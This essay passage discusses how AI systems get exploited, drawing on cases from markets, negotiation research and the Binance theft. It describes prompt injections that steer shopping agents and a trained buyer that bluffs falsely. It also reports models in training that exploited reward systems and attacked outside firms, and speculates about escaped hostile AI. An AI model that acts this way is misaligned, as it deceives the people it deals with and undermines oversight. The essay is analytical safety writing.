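Developers could also rewind training. They would train the main system for a while, have people examine the result, update the overseer, and then repeat the training from an earlier saved state with the improved overseer. An exploit that people had caught would not carry over into the next stage, so the overseer would only need to avoid being fooled by the same exploit twice. Comparing the two runs might also reveal exploits, since a model that behaves very differently under the newer overseer may have been exploiting the older one. Gleave expected the whole method to need much more human feedback than ordinary training, and it still depends on people recognizing the exploit.

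A judge could also answer "I don't know" and pass the case to a person. Suppose developers train the judge with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, 0 for declining to answer, and −9 for a mistake. It should then give a verdict only if it is more than 90% confident, because at 90% the expected reward is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. This would catch cases in which the judge has low confidence. It would not have caught KataGo's mistake, since KataGo was usually more than 99% confident while it was losing its ring. For the judge to decline at that level of confidence, the penalty for a mistake would have to be more than 99, and the judge would then pass many ordinary cases to people.

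The judge would need some sign that it might be wrong besides its own confidence. That sign could be disagreement with a differently trained judge, which worked best among the countermeasures that Wang, Du and colleagues tested on reward models. If answers that the judge leaves undecided earn no reward, the main system learns to stick to familiar answers that are easy to judge, and it may avoid the new ideas that developers hope to get from a more capable system. Sending the undecided answers to people avoids this, as long as those people can tell whether the answers are right.

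## AI agents exploiting other AI agents in markets and services

Once companies let AI agents trade, shop and handle accounts, outsiders can make money from an agent's blind spots. Four conditions made the attack on KataGo possible:

- The victim stayed fixed. KataGo learned nothing from the games it lost.
- Practice was cheap. The team ran its own copy of KataGo and could play about a million games against it.
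- The payoff was clear. Every game ended in a win or a loss, so the training had something definite to improve.
- Strange behavior carried no penalty. KataGo had to keep playing, however absurd the adversary's moves were.

Agents in real markets and services meet these conditions to different degrees.

### Two traders and a broker's algorithm

Two Norwegian day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, separately worked out that the trading algorithm of Timber Hill, a US broker, moved its price after each trade by an amount that didn't depend on the trade's size. According to the shipping newspaper TradeWinds, the two men bought smaller and smaller lots of rarely traded shares, which pushed the price up, and then sold at a profit.

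Suppose the algorithm raises its price by 0.10 kroner after every purchase. A trader buys 1,000 shares at 100 kroner, then makes nine purchases of 10 shares each. Together, the ten purchases raise the price to 101. Selling all 1,090 shares in one trade at that price makes a profit of 1,045 kroner, before fees and the gap between buying and selling prices. The first 1,000 shares account for 1,000 kroner of that profit, and the trader makes the nine small purchases only to raise the price.

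The two made about $50,000. In 2010 a court convicted them of market manipulation and gave them suspended prison sentences of 120 and 90 days. They appealed successfully, and prosecutors took the case to Norway's highest court (Finextra, *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case*). In May 2012 the Supreme Court of Norway (2012) acquitted them by three votes to two. The majority found that their conduct fit the wording of the law against manipulation, but acquitted them because they had acted openly, given no false information, and reacted to an inefficiency in a way that the market seemed to accept.

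Timber Hill's algorithm met most of the conditions. It kept reacting the same way, every trade ended in a profit or loss, and it continued to deal with customers whose orders made little sense as investments. The traders had no copy to practice on, but the flaw was so simple that they didn't need one. According to Information Age, Larsen told a Norwegian newspaper that a few trades were enough to see how the system behaved. The exploiters were people who devised the method by hand.

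### Manipulating shopping agents

Microsoft researchers built a simulated market, described in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), in which AI agents order food or hire contractors for customers while other AI agents answer for the businesses. The researchers wrote misleading descriptions for some businesses. Some descriptions cited fake awards or reviews, some warned of food poisoning at competitors, and others contained prompt injections, such as a false system message ordering agents to choose that business.

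Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these manipulation attempts, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B often sent every payment to the dishonest business when it used prompt injections. Fake awards and reviews also worked on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B.

Businesses could also exploit agents without lying, because the agents tended to accept the first offer that arrived. They chose it between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. GPT-4.1 came closest to comparing offers, but when hiring contractors it still chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was the hardest to manipulate, took the first offer every time in some tests. A business could therefore profit by answering faster instead of charging less, and a test of resistance to false claims would not reveal the problem.

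Giving the agents more options made their decisions worse. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the total benefit to customers (the value of what they got minus the price) fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that agents that contact more unsuitable businesses are more likely to receive a poor offer first. If so, a dishonest seller might get the same effect by filling the search results with fake businesses.

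Neither side of this market learned from experience, and the researchers devised the manipulations by hand. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) describes a way to automate part of the work. Its researchers recorded what a shopping agent bought from a page of eight products over 200 trials, shuffling the products each time. They then gave a second model the page and the products' market shares, and asked it to rewrite one description to appeal more to the agent, without inventing features. The second model worked from this single set of sales figures and did not train against the buyer.

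In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), a shopping platform adjusts its rankings and sellers adjust their listings through reinforcement learning. Each independently learns to exploit the shopping agents' biases because doing so is profitable. Those biases can be large; in one set of tests the paper cites, Claude Sonnet 4 chose products from the top half of the listings 77% of the time.

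### What the weaker bargainer loses

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain with one another over real electronics, vehicles and houses. The seller knew the wholesale cost, the buyer had a budget, and neither knew the other's figure.

When DeepSeek-R1 sold to a weaker model, the buyer paid 1.1% to 2.1% more than DeepSeek-R1 would have paid. When DeepSeek-R1 bought from a weaker model, the seller received 6.9% to 14.1% less than DeepSeek-R1 would have, with GPT-3.5 doing worst. The percentage loss of profit can be much greater. If a seller's costs are 80% of the usual price, a price 14.1% lower cuts its profit by about 70%.

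Some agents also broke their users' limits. Qwen2.5-7B went over budget 11.8% of the time as a buyer and below cost 7.9% of the time as a seller. In other conversations, the seller asked early on about the buyer's budget. Many buyers revealed it, despite instructions not to unless necessary, and some then accepted a price above the listed price.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found a similar gap in a market for people's real belongings. Claude agents bought and sold for 69 employees, who could not intervene once trading began. The company ran four versions of the market at once and honored the deals from one of them. In two of the others, each employee had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest.

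For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was $20.05. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

The people with the weaker agent didn't notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 on average and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

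These losses matter to users, but they aren't exploits like the one against KataGo, because a stronger agent that gets better terms is simply better at bargaining. The equivalent of KataGo's cyclic adversary would be a poor bargainer that beats one particular strong agent and loses to everyone else. Project Vend, an earlier experiment in which Claude ran a small business in Anthropic's office, came closer to this, although the exploiters were people rather than AI agents. Ordinary customers got discounts just by talking to Claude.

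### An agent trained to bargain

Models without special training are not very good at exploiting each other. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave agents information about what the other side wanted. The agents understood it accurately but did not reliably get better deals, and the opening offers largely determined the outcome.

Training can change that. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer with 30 billion parameters against a fixed seller built on the same starting model. (This is not the Liu who led the quiz experiment on persuasion.) If the buyer's budget is B, the seller's cost is C and they agree on a price P, the buyer's reward is

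R = (B − P) / |B − C|

If the buyer's budget is $50 and the seller's cost is $30, the buyer scores 0.75 for a deal at $35, 0 for walking away, and −1 for offering more than the budget.

The buyer first learned to open with very low offers, but sellers began to walk away, so it raised them. Later it went back to low offers and kept sellers talking for longer. In one test it had $56 to spend on a product listed at $70. It opened at $10, eventually claimed it could pay no more than $30, and got that price. The claim was false, although the reward had no specific term for bluffing.

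| Buyer | Average reward against the training seller | Average reward against GPT-5.4 as seller |
|---|---|---|
| The same model before training | 0.01 | −0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Trained buyer | 0.77 | 0.41 |

The training reproduced all four conditions from Go, but most of what the buyer learned seems to be general skill. The trained buyer's reward fell by about half against GPT-5.4, a seller it had not faced before, but the GPT-5.4 buyer's reward also fell by about half against that seller. This suggests that GPT-5.4 is a tougher seller and that the trained buyer did not depend on the quirks of one opponent.

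The researchers' software also blocked any offer below the seller's cost, so the buyer couldn't exploit the seller's worst errors. Newer agents still make errors of this kind. In experiments described in *Who Should Know What?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept offers that would have lost it money, even though it knew what the goods cost it as a seller or were worth to it as a buyer. An exploiter trained without such safeguards might learn to cause these errors.

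An AI agent may be able to exploit another without interacting with it directly. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained bystander agents that could affect their victims only through a shared environment. The bystanders cut the victims' win rate by 87% to 96% on four StarCraft II maps, and by 80% and 40% in two driving simulations.

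### The Binance theft

In October 2026, attackers stole $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly with the help of one of the company's own AI tools. *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) traces the attack to June, when an engineer installed malicious software while trying to get a popular AI coding tool. Binance replaced the computer, but the attackers had already gathered information about the company's developers. In September, another engineer downloaded an infected assignment during a fake job interview.

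On October 20 the attackers moved from that engineer's computer to two others. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, they used the internal AI tool for this step. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told the newspaper that all the other steps used familiar methods and needed no AI model. By October 29 the attackers had reached the systems that control Binance's wallets.

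The exploiters were people, and no public evidence suggests that they trained an attack. It is also unclear whether they tricked the AI tool or used it with stolen access, so the theft may not have involved a blind spot. But it does show how little attackers can lose when an attempt fails. By its own count, Binance had stopped 57 other North Korean attempts that year, and each failure left the attackers free to try again.

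### Who has exploited whom

| Case | Setting | Exploiter | Origin of the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timber Hill trades | Real market | People | By hand |
| Project Vend | Real shop | People | By hand |
| Binance theft | Real company | People | By hand |
| *Magentic Marketplace* | Simulation | Researchers | By hand |
| *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* | Simulated shop | AI | Written by a model from sales figures |
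| Zhu and colleagues; Project Deal | Simulated deals; real belongings | Stronger AI | General skill, with no special training |
| *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* | Simulation | AI | Learned by optimization |
| Liu and colleagues | Simulation | AI | Learned by optimization |
| Peng and colleagues | Simulation | AI | Learned by optimization |

People carried out all three real-world exploits by hand, while every AI trained to exploit others did so in a simulation. There seems to be no well-documented case of someone training an AI to exploit another company's agent and then using it in a real market. This lack of documented cases is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a firm with a profitable exploit would keep it secret and the victim might not notice.

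The closest exception is the 2026 incident in which OpenAI models in training exploited an internal software system and later attacked outside companies. Training had rewarded their exploits, but the internal system was ordinary software rather than another AI. The four conditions are most fully met inside AI companies, where a model in training can query a reward model hundreds of thousands of times.

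Online auctions seem well suited to a trained exploiter. Bidding programs may compete thousands of times a day, every sale has a price, and an unusual bid that loses costs nothing. If a rival's program always raised its bid by a fixed step up to some limit, an exploiter could learn to push it to that limit and then drop out, leaving the rival to overpay. Such exploits are harder to learn when rivals change their budgets and software, and a bidder often can't see the others' bids. There is little public evidence about how often these exploits succeed.

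### Defenses that KataGo lacked

During a match, KataGo could respond to an attack only by choosing its next move. A company that deploys an agent has more options.

An agent's operator can update it after seeing unusual losses, so an exploit has to pay for itself before then. Adapting the ring attack to KataGo's May 2024 network took 293 GPU-days, or about $14,000 if a GPU costs $2 an hour. If an exploiter gained $2.68 per deal, the amount Opus gained as a seller in Project Deal, it would need more than 5,200 deals to recover that cost.

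But the company has to notice the losses first, and the people Haiku represented did not notice theirs. FAR AI suggests in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* that agents might learn to detect and resist exploitation while in use. An attacker could exploit this learning by feeding the agent misleading experience that teaches it new mistakes.

A company can also make its agent less predictable. If Timber Hill had added random variation to its price changes, the traders would have needed more trades to find the pattern. The number of trades needed grows with the square of the variation, so ten times as much variation would require about 100 times as many trades. But the average price change would remain, so a patient trader could still profit from it, and honest customers would have to put up with erratic prices. Randomness removes a weakness completely only when the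 right mixture of choices leaves nothing to exploit, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Usage limits slow an attacker's practice. If a service allows 20 negotiations per account per day, an attacker with one account would need 137 years to complete a million negotiations. With 10,000 accounts it would take five days, so the limit works only if accounts are hard to get. Attackers can also practice elsewhere, because many companies build their agents on the same few models, which anyone can download or rent. The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained also did well against GPT-5.4 without having practiced on it.

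Refusing to deal can be a very effective defense. When the same researchers told the seller to reject nearly all offers, the trained buyer's average reward fell from 0.77 to 0.12. Such a seller would also lose many honest customers. A minimum price drives away fewer of them, but it gives the seller less protection. In the main tests the seller could not go below its cost, and the trained buyer still captured 84% of the available gain in the deals it completed. Refusal doesn't help against attackers like the bystanders that Peng and colleagues trained, since the victim never agreed to deal with them.

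Finally, a victim can go to court, but Timber Hill's case shows that judges may see the exploitation of a predictable algorithm as fair trading. The majority gave weight to the traders' openness and honesty, so a seller who invents awards or hides instructions in a listing would have a weaker defense, though laws differ between countries. Anthropic notes that legal frameworks for AI models that make deals on people's behalf don't exist yet. Recovering the money can also be difficult. Binance and other platforms froze about $2.85 billion, or 45% of what the attackers stole, but courts have little power over thieves whom a government protects.

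### If capable systems remain exploitable

FAR AI's essay also considers a future in which AI systems remain exploitable no matter how capable they become. Even a system that aimed to serve people's interests would then be dangerous, because a hostile government or another AI system could trick it into acting against those interests.

AI systems may end up exploiting one another continually. FAR AI notes that conflict is usually very destructive, but thinks conflict between AI systems might mostly transfer wealth between owners and so do less damage than war. The Timber Hill trades transferred wealth in this way. But an attack that makes cars crash, as in the driving simulations, would destroy far more than the attacker gained.

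Deterrence might keep such attacks in check. An attacker who weighs costs against benefits will hold back if

chance of punishment × cost of punishment > gain from the attack

After the freeze, about $3.5 billion of the money stolen from Binance was still missing. If the thieves had expected to keep that much and had thought they had a 50% chance of being punished, only a punishment that cost them more than $7 billion would have deterred them.

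FAR AI expects this kind of balance to be unstable. Countries can usually trace a nuclear missile to its launch site, but it is hard to prove who was behind a cyberattack, and many more groups can carry one out. US agencies blamed North Korea for the Binance theft within days, and North Korea denied it. Exploitable AI could make attribution even harder, since an attacker might act through someone else's agent.

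Constant conflict would hurt most AI systems and their owners, so they would have a reason to make an agreement like an arms control treaty. FAR AI imagines AI systems that modify themselves so that they provably cannot attack others that have joined the agreement. It would be difficult to verify that they had done so, and if the inspectors were AI systems, they might have blind spots too.

Without an agreement, one system might get far enough ahead to defend itself against all the others. FAR AI warns that this would concentrate power dangerously, but thinks it might still be better than endless conflict. Several developers could also jointly build a single system to balance their interests. FAR AI compares this to the Baruch Plan, a proposal to give the United Nations a permanent monopoly over nuclear technology.

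Robustness might also improve suddenly after a long period of failure, as happened in cryptography. For decades, codebreakers kept defeating new ciphers, but the Advanced Encryption Standard, adopted in 2001, has withstood intense study. FAR AI thinks AI defenders could win in the same way if there are methods that are hard to discover but almost impossible to break.

### Beating a hostile system through its blind spots

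If an amateur can beat a superhuman Go program, people might hope to beat a hostile AI system in the same way. The system could be better than its opponents at almost everything and still have a fatal flaw it hadn't detected.

But Pelrine learned how to beat KataGo from an adversary that had practiced on a copy of it. Without a copy, people would have to look for a flaw while dealing with the real system, which could watch them, remember what they tried and change its behavior. A Go player who loses can play again, but a failed attempt against a hostile system might reveal the plan or leave no chance for another.

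People could practice on a similar system instead. The cyclic adversary won 3.5% of its games when it was transferred to ELF OpenGo. If their exploit transferred only that well, it would have a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts, but a single attempt would fail more than 96% of the time. Adjusting the attack between games improved the odds against Leela Zero, but that also required being able to lose and try again.

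The hope is more realistic if the hostile system is an escaped copy of a model whose developer still has the weights. The developer could then train adversaries against its own copy, with even better access than the Go researchers had. This would work only while the two copies stayed similar. A capable system might retrain itself, or use the same method to find and fix its own flaws. It could also practice on models of its human opponents to find their weaknesses.

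The flaw would also have to affect the outcome. Capturing a large ring of stones usually decides a game of Go, but a hostile system that misreads certain images or bargains badly might be just as dangerous as one that doesn't.

Developers could search for useful exploits before releasing a model and keep them secret in case they needed to stop the model. They would then have to leave those flaws unrepaired, and criminals who found the same flaws could use them against every ordinary copy of the model.
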